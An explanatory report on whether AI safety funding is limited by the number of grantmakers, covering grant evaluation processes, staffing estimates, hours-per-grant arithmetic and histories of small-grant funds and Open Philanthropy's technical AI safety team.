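# Grantmaker staff capacity as a limit on AI safety funding

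## How a grant is evaluated, and when staff time is the limit

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of this work is done at nonprofits and universities, and much of that depends on philanthropic grants. Grantmakers find projects, investigate them and recommend grants to whoever controls the money. Since 2023, several large funders in the field have reported that they could not spend as much as they wanted because they had too few grantmakers to evaluate proposals. Such a funder is staff-limited, meaning that with more grantmakers and the same amount of money, it would make more grants it judges worthwhile.

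Donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late that year), gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend about $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

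The other funders are much smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory last updated in November 2026, lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and guides their giving; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz as well; the Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors; and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is only now starting to fund this field. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, whose safety grants go mostly to academic research, according to the July 2026 edition of the *Bulletin*. The November forecasts for 2026 total roughly $1.85 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient accounts for more than half.

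### From application to renewal

When a group asks Coefficient Giving for funding, a grant investigator, the staff member responsible for the proposal, talks with them and, if the idea looks promising, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* calls this stage "strong interest". It is meant to keep both sides from spending weeks on a grant that senior staff would never approve. Some teams skip it, for example when they renew an earlier grant or when the group has already sent a full proposal through an open call (a public invitation to apply).

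In the grant investigation that follows, the investigator asks what the group would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and how much it could achieve with a larger or smaller sum. Applicants have reason to present their work well, so investigators also speak to former colleagues and neutral experts. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates matter less in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy, and much depends on judgement about people. 80,000 Hours gives an example blended from real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at subordinates, but they have since taken anger management training and their present team seems content. The investigator has to decide whether that history should still count against the proposal, and how to monitor the situation if the grant goes ahead. The funder can also pay for only part of the work, or promise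 a second instalment if the group reaches certain milestones.

All this typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. In an earlier version of the same guidance, from when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, the figure for the applicant's time was 2 to 10 hours. According to that version, staff could finish investigating a small or urgent request, or an organisation they knew well, within a week.

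If the case still looks strong, the investigator writes a fuller recommendation for a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks. Then an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures foundation, does legal checks and formally approves the payment. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this step go through, so Coefficient Giving's own staff effectively make the decision beforehand.

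Approvers' time is also limited, and Open Philanthropy found a way to ration it early on. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a March 2017 update, Toner described what staff called the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could give away the last 10% after only basic checks for risk to the organisation. The more the leadership trusted an investigator, the less checking each grant needed, and Toner explicitly described this as a way to save staff capacity.

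After payment, the investigator usually checks in with the group, commonly every six months. If the group wants more money when the grant is ending, someone has to investigate again. Renewals can be quicker than first grants, but they still take time. So a funder that makes ninety one-year grants this year has up to ninety renewals to consider next year before it looks at any new groups.

### Passive and active grantmaking

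Passive grantmaking means evaluating proposals that applicants send in, though a good investigator will often talk an applicant into a different budget, an extra hire or a more ambitious plan. In active grantmaking, the staff decide what work is missing and then find and back people to do it. They might write an outline for an organisation that does not exist and pitch it to possible founders, or persuade an existing grantee to take on something new. For example, while Julian Hazell was a grantmaker at Coefficient, he noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation and existing grantee, start one for practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, Hazell's advice and a grant led it to go ahead.

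In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that strategy work and the search for founders take far more staff capacity per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Muehlhauser is a managing director at Coefficient and was recruiting at the time, but his claim is plausible because an applicant with a budget and a plan has already done much of the work. A funder might therefore have enough staff to handle applications but far too few to develop strategy or look for founders.

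### How many people do this work

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent about twenty minutes on this very rough estimate and described it as low-confidence. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raised it to between 70 and 90.

Manifund's November 2026 funder bulletin counted 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams alone, up from about 30 in the July edition. Its staff figures for all the funders add up to about 140, but that total includes a share of operations, communications and fundraising staff, and many of the entries are the compiler's best guesses. Even so, with 43 people at one funder, the total number of grant investigators has probably passed 60, the top of Hazell's range, since March, unless many of those 43 do other work. Neither count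 deals well with the part-time evaluators whom some funders hire for a few months at a time.

The exact number of people may not matter much to the argument about capacity. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Dividing the bulletin's $1.85 billion by its 140 staff, including support workers, still gives about $13 million per person.

### The arithmetic of hours

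Vetting capacity is the number and depth of grant investigations that a funder's staff can complete in a given period. Let *H* be the hours that staff have for investigations in a year, *h* the hours that each grant takes, and *a* the average size of a grant. Then:

- grants made = *H* / *h*
- money moved = (*H* / *h*) × *a*

A funder that wants to spend more has to make larger grants, shorten its investigations or find more people.

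Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators and would make over $140 million in grants that year. Hazell guessed that about a third of the job went on things other than grantmaking, such as advice to grantees, internal memos and hiring. If each investigator works 1,800 hours a year, that leaves 1,200 hours each for grantmaking, or 3,600 for the three of them. This total rests on assumptions and is probably too high, because the team was smaller earlier in the year.

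The hours spent per grant are harder to estimate. In 2017 a member of Open Philanthropy's staff made a rough guess of 13 to 75 hours for each grant distributed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit then running its own small grants programme, published the guess in a comparison of costs. No large funder appears to have published a newer estimate. Coefficient's current guidance gives the length of an investigation in months and the hours it takes the applicant, but not the hours it takes staff. Forty hours, a full working week, is near the middle of the old range. The Centre's own first round is at least compatible with that figure. It took about 740 staff hours for 22 grants, or about 34 hours each, though a good part of that time went into setting up the programme.

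| Hours per grant | Grants three investigators can make in a year | Average grant needed to move $140 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (low end of the 2017 guess) | about 277 | $0.5 million |
| 40 (assumed) | 90 | $1.6 million |
| 75 (high end of the 2017 guess) | 48 | $2.9 million |

An average of $1.6 million is plausible. By Manifund's count, Coefficient made 232 AI safety grants in 2025 worth $409 million in total, or about $1.8 million each.

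The limit is probably tighter than the middle row suggests. Jake Mendel, one of the three investigators, wrote of spending most working time on attracting better proposals, by drafting open calls and pitching research ideas to people who might pursue them. If half of the 3,600 hours were spent on this, the remaining 1,800 would be enough for 45 grants at 40 hours each, and the average grant would have to rise to $3.1 million. Time spent on rejected proposals comes out of the same hours, and it is unclear whether the 2017 guess allowed for it.

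Larger grants save less staff time than their size suggests, because the hours of investigation per grant, *h*, rise with the average grant, *a*. Toner wrote that Open Philanthropy investigated larger grants more, as a careful funder should. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), a review of a Longview fund written for the donor organisation Giving What We Can, found the same pattern across two funders: Longview made fewer, larger grants and could spend more time on each, while the Long-Term Future Fund made many small ones and spent less time on each. Suppose that doubling the average grant raises the investigation from 40 hours to 60. Three investigators then make 60 grants and move about $187 million, a third more than before. If hours rose in full proportion to grant size, the investigators would move no more money than before.

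With shorter investigations, a grantmaker would fund some bad grants it would otherwise have caught and miss some good ones that nobody had time to understand. The remaining option is to hire more people. In the middle row, an additional investigator adds 1,200 hours a year, enough to evaluate 30 grants worth about $47 million in total. This is roughly consistent with Muehlhauser's statement that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million. But new staff need managers, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that Coefficient could take on only so many people early in their careers before it needed more experienced ones to supervise them.

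### Other reasons for unspent money

This arithmetic gives a ceiling on what a team can do, but it doesn't prove that a funder is limited by staff time. A team may be well below its ceiling because there is little worth funding, because it has set a high funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant), or because its donors have ruled out some of the best projects. These explanations look alike from the outside, since in each case money stays in the bank, but they should leave different evidence.

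| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Effect of adding grantmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Too few grantmakers | Proposals wait in a queue; staff turn some away unread; open calls close while good applications are still arriving | More grants, of about the same quality |
| Few good proposals | Staff read everything promptly and reject most of it on its merits | Few extra grants, or weaker ones |
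| High funding bar | Staff complete investigations and decline projects they think useful | Little change, whereas a lower bar would release money with the same staff |
| Donor restrictions | Refusals cluster in certain subjects whatever the quality, and other funders take some of those projects up | No change in the restricted subjects |

Some of the traces in the first row have appeared. In its late 2025 job notice for technical AI safety grantmakers, Coefficient Giving said that the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because of limited staff capacity, and that new hires would make possible, among other things, a longer-running open call. Hazell has also described plausible proposals that Coefficient rejected or left waiting because it lacked staff time. Mendel reported that as the technical team tripled in size, its grants roughly tripled too, with about the same impact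 per dollar. Mendel's report is the strongest of this evidence because it comes closest to an experiment. But the team was assessing its own work, and the field was growing at the same time, so the supply of good proposals may have risen along with the headcount. Much of this testimony also comes from recruitment material, whose writers had an incentive to stress the shortage. The 80,000 Hours review is not independent either, because Coefficient is the publisher's main funder and used to employ the writer.

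A shortage of proposals is hard to distinguish from a shortage of staff when grantmakers can help start projects. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had received no good applications for many of the gaps it considered critical. If grantmakers only review applications, more staff would not help. Muehlhauser's answer was to have staff look for founders and help them start the missing projects, which requires more grantmakers. A sceptic could reply that the real shortage is of capable founders, and that recruiting them mostly moves them from one useful job to another. Settling this would require comparing projects that grantmakers initiated with those proposed to them, and funders publish very little about that.

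A respected organisation may be short of money for reasons unrelated to grantmakers' time. In a reply to a critic, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why Coefficient might not fill such an organisation's funding gap. The organisation may want a wider range of donors and be seeking money elsewhere. Its extra spending may do some good but fall below the bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff did not have time to investigate again so quickly, or it may be in the queue for renewal. Only the last two reasons involve staff time. If a proposal has gone unfunded for a while, other funders may also have seen it and rejected it for good reasons.

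The bar is not always visible. Townsend found that Longview had no defined threshold in 2023 and ranked its opportunities against each other instead, partly because keeping a threshold up to date would have taken time away from finding and assessing grants. A funder can also hold money back on purpose, which makes it harder to tell whether staff time is the limit. In about 2015, Open Philanthropy said it had chosen to build its staff and knowledge before giving on a large scale, although Good Ventures hoped to give away several billion dollars over the coming decades. It saw a good chance that within five to ten years it would have more opportunities than dollars. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving had around $1 billion to allocate across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained".

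Donor restrictions are the hardest limit to detect. 80,000 Hours noted that Good Ventures has in the past stopped funding some of the causes that Open Philanthropy worked on. Such restrictions would hardly show in the approval figures, where more than 99.5% of recommended grants go through, because investigators know what their donor will not pay for and presumably do not spend weeks writing it up. Evidence is more likely to be found in the subjects where a funder recommends nothing, and in projects that other donors fund soon after a refusal.

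Even a real shortage of grantmakers can result partly from a funder's choice to keep a high bar for hiring. Mendel raised the question of why a team so short of labour did not lower its hiring standards. The answer was that it would lower them slightly, but that going much further would do slow, diffuse damage over the long term, and that holding back might still be the wrong choice.

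## Small-grant funds from 2017 to today

Small grants take more staff time per dollar than large ones, and the funds that make them ran short of evaluators years before Open Philanthropy reported the problem. Most of these funds grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and counts AI risk among its main concerns.

### EA Grants

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism set aside £500,000 for EA Grants, a programme for individuals and groups that it thought were too small for Open Philanthropy to notice. The first round drew 722 applications. Three staff members rejected 413 of them on a first reading, scored the rest on track record, values and plans, and interviewed 63 people, most of them in three ten-minute conversations. They chose 22 to fund and passed another 11 to Open Philanthropy. They allocated £369,924 immediately and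 held back the rest for grantees who did well.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had already spent about 740 staff hours and expected to spend another 100 on mentoring and legal compliance. Dividing £500,000 by 840 hours gives £595 per hour, which the Centre rounded to £600. Counting only the money allocated by then and the hours already worked gives £500 per hour. The Centre estimated about £20,000 per hour for Open Philanthropy, assuming its staff would need about 25 hours to give away £500,000.

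The comparison is unfair to the smaller programme because its hours include setup, while the estimate for Open Philanthropy leaves out the years spent building that institution. Even so, part of the gap is inherent in small grants. The Centre spent only about an hour per application, but it had to read 33 applications for every grant it made.

The Centre valued an hour of its staff's time at about £56, so 840 hours came to £47,000, or 9% of the fund. One colleague thought the rate should be at least twice as high. The staff estimated that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened at all without the grants.

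The staff had more trouble with proposals outside their own fields. Some of these looked promising, but they felt unqualified to judge them and turned most down. They sent several animal welfare applications to Open Philanthropy for the same reason.

After the first round, the programme got too little attention because, until December 2018, various employees ran it alongside other jobs. *Update on CEA's EA Grants program* (Ross, 2019) describes the resulting poor records, grants promised verbally without full documentation, and at least one grantee who waited about a year to be paid. Ross, whom the Centre hired to run the programme full-time, spent most of the first nine months fixing these problems and made only 11 grants, worth about $150,000. By late 2019, Ross thought the programme would probably not continue in its existing form. It had lacked staff time for evaluation, and also for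 bookkeeping and payments, which estimates of vetting capacity tend to leave out.

### The Long-Term Future Fund under one manager

The Centre had also launched EA Funds, a platform where donors give to a themed fund and its manager chooses the grants. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, managed two of the funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. He was meant to support projects he liked but could not fund through Open Philanthropy, and this work was supposed to take him little extra time.

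After about a year, the Long-Term Future Fund had made one grant, of roughly $14,000. It still held $348,167, according to *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, a complaint Henry Stanley posted in early 2018. Large cryptocurrency donations then raised the balance above $1 million.

In an April 2018 update, Beckstead said he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects because he had no time to vet them properly. He worried less about wasted money than about other harms. A weak project might represent important ideas badly, or survive for years and keep a better one from taking its place. He advised small applicants to try EA Grants. But that July, a critic pointed out in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) that EA Grants was closed to applications, and urged donors to stop giving to the two funds until something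 changed.

When he stepped down, Beckstead gave a fuller explanation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds an update from CEA* (2018). Open Philanthropy's budget had grown faster than he expected, so he came across few good grants that Open Philanthropy could not make itself. He could have searched for more, but thought his time was better spent on its larger grants. That was a reasonable choice for someone who can direct thousands of pounds an hour, but small applicants still had nobody to read their proposals.

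Beckstead emptied the fund in July 2018, dividing about $917,000 among four organisations he already knew: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism itself (Beckstead 2018, *July 2018*). He set the amounts roughly in proportion to their staff numbers, with extra for MIRI, and suggested spending the money on things that would save employees time, such as childcare and better electronics. For his opinions of the grantees, he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's existing write-ups. The grants took very little new vetting, but by his own account the recipients were much less short of funds than they used to be.

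### What the committee changed

In autumn 2018 a committee of five took over, with Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, the Centre for Effective Altruism promised three grant rounds a year and predicted that five people would put more total effort into finding and vetting grants. It also hoped that more people would gain grantmaking experience.

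The committee rushed its first round to finish before the December giving season. It had about $120,000 and spent $95,500. The managers wrote in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) that they left money unspent because they lacked time to evaluate many applications they found promising. They had received more than 50 requests from smaller projects and would have liked to give those about $250,000, about twice what the fund held, so even with unlimited time they would soon have run out of money.

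The next round was much larger because of an unexpected donation of about $715,000. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Eighteen of them, totaling 71% of the money, went to individuals and small projects, the kind of applicant Beckstead had lacked the time to consider.

Habryka's notes on that round show that some grants received little checking. He was least confident about a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety. He had heard good things about Lummis but had not had time to check them, and wrote that with slightly more time he would probably have talked to Lummis. He accepted the risk partly because the grant was the smallest of the round. He also doubted that the research direction of Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, would lead to much, and would probably not have recommended Turner's $30,000 grant without endorsements from other researchers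 whose judgement he trusted.

Fallshaw left within a year. *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (Deere, Gertler and Malone, 2019) reports that his email mentioned only a lack of time.

### Was vetting the problem?

While the committee was still new, Toon Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, asked why so much money was not reaching new organisations. Effective altruists had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people who could not find jobs in the movement. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could use that money to hire those people, and knew at least five of the founders personally.

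Alfrink offered two hypotheses. Under the "high standards" hypothesis, grantmakers have looked at the new groups and think they are not good enough, perhaps because the grantmakers want to protect the movement's reputation. Under the "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis, funders have too few staff to tell in time whether a group is good enough, so they hold off or give to an established organisation. Alfrink suspected both were true and thought the standards were too high.

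The evidence was mostly anecdotal. One funder interviewed a startup and then rejected it. When the founders asked why, the funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate that kind of project, so it relied more on the strength of references. Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not given one when Alfrink wrote. At one point, the fourth funder told the startup that it lacked the capacity to review the application sufficiently.

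Both stories come from people seeking funding, and Alfrink first posted them anonymously to avoid jeopardising projects that the same funders might support. He also cited Beckstead's payments to established groups, but a commenter pointed out that the new committee had already begun to fund less established ones. The second startup's story still shows how deference can make a shortage worse. The four funders together had the vetting capacity of one, and none of the others could correct that one's mistakes or delays.

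Three people with experience of the process replied, and each thought the shortage lay elsewhere. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, formerly the EA Community Fund, said that vetting was not its bottleneck. Its first open round drew far fewer applications than expected, and the managers could have spent longer on each. They funded about a quarter. The manager was reasonably confident that about half fell below the bar and did not investigate those further. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and investigating them usually confirmed the manager's first impression. After asking around, the manager concluded that few people were starting projects of this kind, though other fields might differ. The manager also concluded that the fund should do more mentoring and outreach. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round.

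A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought Alfrink was roughly right, but that "vetting" was too narrow a word. Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easier grants, and those that remained needed more work, so the hours per grant in the earlier arithmetic were rising. The case for a grant might be confusing, or the staff might not know the applicants. An inexperienced team might need advice or help finding more people, and some groups had the wrong goal and had to be persuaded to change it. The grantmaker believed that lowering the standard for grants would be bad for the world, but could not explain why, and wanted the movement to develop more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

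Jan Kulveit, whose AI safety summer school had received $21,000 in the committee's first round, argued that the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. Grantmakers often lack the knowledge to assess an ambitious AI project, so they ask an expert. If the project is complicated enough, junior experts hesitate to endorse it, and the question goes to a handful of senior people who are busy with other work. On this view, hiring more grantmakers helps less than expected because they all consult the same people. Kulveit wanted a system to make better use of those experts, borrowing ideas from academic peer review and structured debate.

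Another commenter objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund, and that EA funders, like them, mostly judge the team. That may be true of many projects, but for technical research, Habryka's reasoning about Turner, published soon afterwards, closely fits Kulveit's account.

The replies don't really contradict each other, since they concern different kinds of funding. More evaluators would have done little for the Meta Fund. Open Philanthropy could have used more if they were experienced enough to advise applicants. In technical AI safety, more evaluators would have helped only to the extent that they could decide on grants without senior researchers.

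Another commenter pointed out that a funder with low enough standards needs no vetting, and that no amount of vetting is enough if the standards are high enough. This applies to all three, and it means that whether a funder has too few evaluators always depends on its standards. Alfrink's two hypotheses are therefore harder to separate than they look.

In 2021, Alfrink returned to the subject and suggested that grantmakers could do less vetting in advance if they made short exploratory grants on their own authority, talked to each grantee regularly, and stopped paying once they lost confidence. He had been funded this way himself, and the monthly conversations had helped him decide when to quit. This approach lets the evaluator see real work instead of a proposal, but it requires more renewals.

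### Ten times the money, still part-time

The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time evaluators soon had many more applications to review. When Asya Bergal joined in 2020, the fund had five managers and received around 50 applications in each of its three yearly rounds. As chair from February 2021, Bergal let people apply at any time. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

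| Period | Who decided | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Beckstead alone | 4 | $917,000 | $229,000 |
| Early 2019 | Five part-time managers | 21 | $875,150 | $42,000 |
| 2020 | About five part-time managers | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Part-time managers, nine of them by mid-2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 |

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that in the last of these periods, the fund accepted 37.4% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. If nine managers kept those hours for 16 months, they worked between about 1,900 and 6,200 hours in total. That is 6 to 19 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications, and they awarded roughly $2,000 to $6,500 per hour worked. EA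 Grants had awarded about $800 per hour. The average grant was not much larger than in 2017, so most of the increase probably came from a far higher acceptance rate and from not having to build a programme from scratch.

This also caused other problems for applicants and managers. In Bergal (2023), *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the departing chair wrote that the fund had become less reliable and often could not answer urgent requests in time. The mean response time over the fund's history was 54 days, well above the recent median, because a few people waited a very long time. One applicant commented on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) payout report that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The managers apologised for missing the emails.

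By then a single manager evaluated most applications, with Bergal as a second reader. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants so that managers could spend that time on applications. The managers also discussed grants less. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Hiring was difficult because the people the fund wanted preferred to focus on their main jobs, and Bergal was not sure they were wrong to do so. A former manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool and should take people with more time and less expertise. The former manager had also become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. This is a danger when busy evaluators depend on references from people they know.

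Even so, money was the Long-Term Future Fund's most pressing limit in 2023. The fund had raised its bar for grants after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022. Under the new bar, it would not have made 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. By July 2023 it had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still passed, and its reserves covered about one month of spending. EA Funds was seeking another $3.84 million for it over six months. The fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* later described proposals that it had narrowly rejected and could have funded with more donations. More grantmakers would have shortened the wait in 2023 but could hardly have increased the number of grants, so the fund was overworked but not, strictly speaking, limited by staff.

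### Volunteer evaluators at ACX Grants

A grantmaker can also cover many fields without a large staff by asking specialists for a few hours each. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, does this in ACX Grants, which funds projects ranging from crop genetics to AI policy. The 2025 round received 654 applications and funded 42 (Alexander 2025, *ACX Grants Results 2025*). Most of the published grants were between $5,000 and $100,000. Volunteer experts in biology, health, AI and other subjects assessed the shortlist.

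He told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. He had turned some down because the evaluators could not examine their ideas in enough depth to feel comfortable, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. He did not say how many fell into each group, so the results show that vetting was one limit but not how much it mattered.

About 100 people offered to help but were never called on, because no grant clearly matched their expertise. The AI evaluators included Habryka, of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Jake Mendel, of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team. Kulveit's argument implies this pattern, in which willing helpers go unused while several funders draw on the same few specialists.

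### A full-time successor

The Long-Term Future Fund went back to fixed rounds in early 2025. It asked people to apply by 15 February and promised answers by 31 March, with most payments by the end of April. EA Funds then paused all grantmaking in June and July, according to a later report by the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund.

The managers closed the fund in 2026. EA Funds put its lifetime total at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Subtracting the periods with known totals leaves at most about $19 million for 2021 and the roughly three years after April 2023 combined. The fund therefore averaged no more than about $6 million a year in its last years, well below its 2022–23 pace of $9 million a year. It closed with about $3.7 million still to distribute.

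Caleb Parikh, its outgoing head, explained the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had moved into the field, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals and companies, or for work close to policy, also created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism and took disproportionate time. Parikh had started to avoid some of them.

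Parikh also disputed that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought it mattered more that people notice important ideas others have overlooked and act on them quickly. He believed full-time grantmakers are poorly placed to do this because they spend too little time building organisations or doing research, so the fund had relied on people who did such work for most of the week. But Parikh granted that small grants benefit from dedicated staff, and Bergal's experience suggests the same. Part-time experts may judge proposals better, but in 2023 some applicants waited months for an evaluation.

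EA Funds decided to run the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with dedicated staff. The fund has a full-time head and was hiring a second grantmaker when it launched with about $1 million. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. The team believes that the field has too few organisations able to use more funding, and that early grants of as little as $25,000 can persuade more people to found them. If so, evaluating small applications now would give larger funders more projects to support later. The team has not yet promised a response time, and plans to publish its first figures before the end of 2026.

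## Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team, 2022 to 2025

In 2023, while the Long-Term Future Fund was running short of money, Open Philanthropy had money for technical AI safety but only one person whose main job was to grant it. Technical safety means research on how to make AI systems reliable and controllable, as opposed to policy work or training. The team had been larger. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, both reported to Nick Beckstead, the former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Asya Bergal spent half her time working for him.

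Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs in 2021, and for a while nobody was clearly in charge. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, handled the bigger grants, such as those to Redwood Research. Bergal handled the smaller ones, including a fellowship for doctoral students. Then Karnofsky left grantmaking too, and Bergal moved full-time to a team that funds training and careers. Ajeya Cotra, who had spent six years at Open Philanthropy writing research reports on AI, took over in late 2022.

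Spending had not fallen along with the headcount. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and a similar amount in the first nine or ten months of 2023. Both figures were considerably higher than those of the previous several years, when more people worked on these grants. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the staffing argument, that fewer grantmakers means less spending. Grant size probably explains part of it, since one large grant to a group like Redwood takes far less time per dollar than a set of fellowships. Cotra thought the total could easily double with more staff.

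### Fifty grants in about six weeks

Cotra had never led a grant before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Hundreds of FTX Foundation grantees now would not receive the money they had been promised, or feared having to give it back, so Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for applications from them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled making 50 grants in about six weeks, mostly to academics. At 40 hours a week, that is about five hours per grant. In 2023 she had said these applicants took up her first few months, but even three months of full-time work would be only about ten hours per grant, below the low end of Open Philanthropy's 2017 guess.

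One inexperienced grantmaker made 50 grants in a few weeks. The FTX Foundation had already chosen the recipients, which must have helped, and Cotra disliked how little she could look into any one proposal. Whether a funder has too few staff therefore depends heavily on how much checking it wants.

### Cotra's explanation in 2023

By 2023, many people in AI safety were saying that funding was tight. Cotra replied publicly that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on the field and saw many projects it would be excited to fund. However, all three of its teams that worked on AI were understaffed, and hers was the worst off, with no members besides her. One person was due to join in October, and Cotra expected to need several months to build up real capacity.

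After the emergency grants, she had spent much of her time renewing existing grants and evaluating projects that Open Philanthropy's advisers had referred to her. She wanted to keep the rest for strategy, hiring, and encouraging researchers to work on the most important problems. She had therefore chosen not to launch an open call, because she could not have kept up with the applications. This also hid the size of the shortage, because researchers who might have applied to a call did not appear in any count of rejected or delayed proposals.

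Cotra warned would-be founders that they might not find it easy to raise money from her. In Open Philanthropy's experience, funding new organisations often led to complications that academic and career grants did not, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. It set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to do a doctorate. But Cotra was very uncertain about this policy, and senior staff had not had time to work out a clear position. She therefore had to think through each such proposal from scratch, which took more of her limited time and made her more reluctant to begin evaluating one.

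Open Philanthropy's funding bar for new organisations was partly a result of the staff shortage. It was also partly based on experience, and that part would have remained however many people Open Philanthropy hired. In 2025, with a larger team, Open Philanthropy still held new organisations to a higher standard and investigated them more thoroughly.

### Careful grantmaking and its costs

Cotra's own approach also limited how much she could spend. She thought most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants between 2015 and 2022 had rested on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted a proper argument for each line of research, covering which problem it addressed, why it might work, and how success would help prevent AI systems from taking over. This took a great deal of reading, writing and talking to people, and she gave out little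 money in the meantime. She also understood the argument that reasonable people would still disagree after all that work and the funder would still want to support a range of approaches, so it could save time by doing so from the start.

As a compromise, Cotra used the old rules of thumb to decide fairly quickly on renewals and requests from people the team already knew. She put deeper work into a narrow open call, launched in late 2023, for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. She explained what a good test would look like, gave good and bad examples, and designed the application form to collect the information she needed. The call led to $25 million in grants, about half of what the team committed in 2024. A broader companion call on AI's effects in the world added $2 million to $3 million. Cotra was fairly happy with the result, but accepted that a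 sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort on each.

Adding people did not obviously speed this up. Several staff worked part-time on the call, and Cotra thought she might have got through the grants faster alone. She described herself as a perfectionist who struggled to delegate, and said her plan for the programme was too vague to hire people for. Karnofsky, her manager, had left around the time she took on the portfolio, and the remaining leaders knew less about AI and had less time to challenge her plan. By mid-2024 she was burning out, and in September she began four months of leave. Any estimate that adds 1,200 hours a year for each new investigator leaves out the time the most experienced person spends managing them.

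### Two admissions

Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outside hire with long experience in technical safety but did not find one. Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024 and built a new team.

Before the team's next open call, a critic complained that Open Philanthropy sent mixed messages about AI safety and seemed to have perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical work. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had limited the programme too much over the previous year or two, partly because the team had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But he added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund.

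Favaloro was planning to hire, so he had no obvious reason to volunteer this. His statement does not fit with a backlog of excellent unread applications. There could still have been a staff shortage, because researchers rarely plan and budget projects for a funder that is not asking for proposals. In that case, more staff would help more by finding and developing projects than by reading applications faster.

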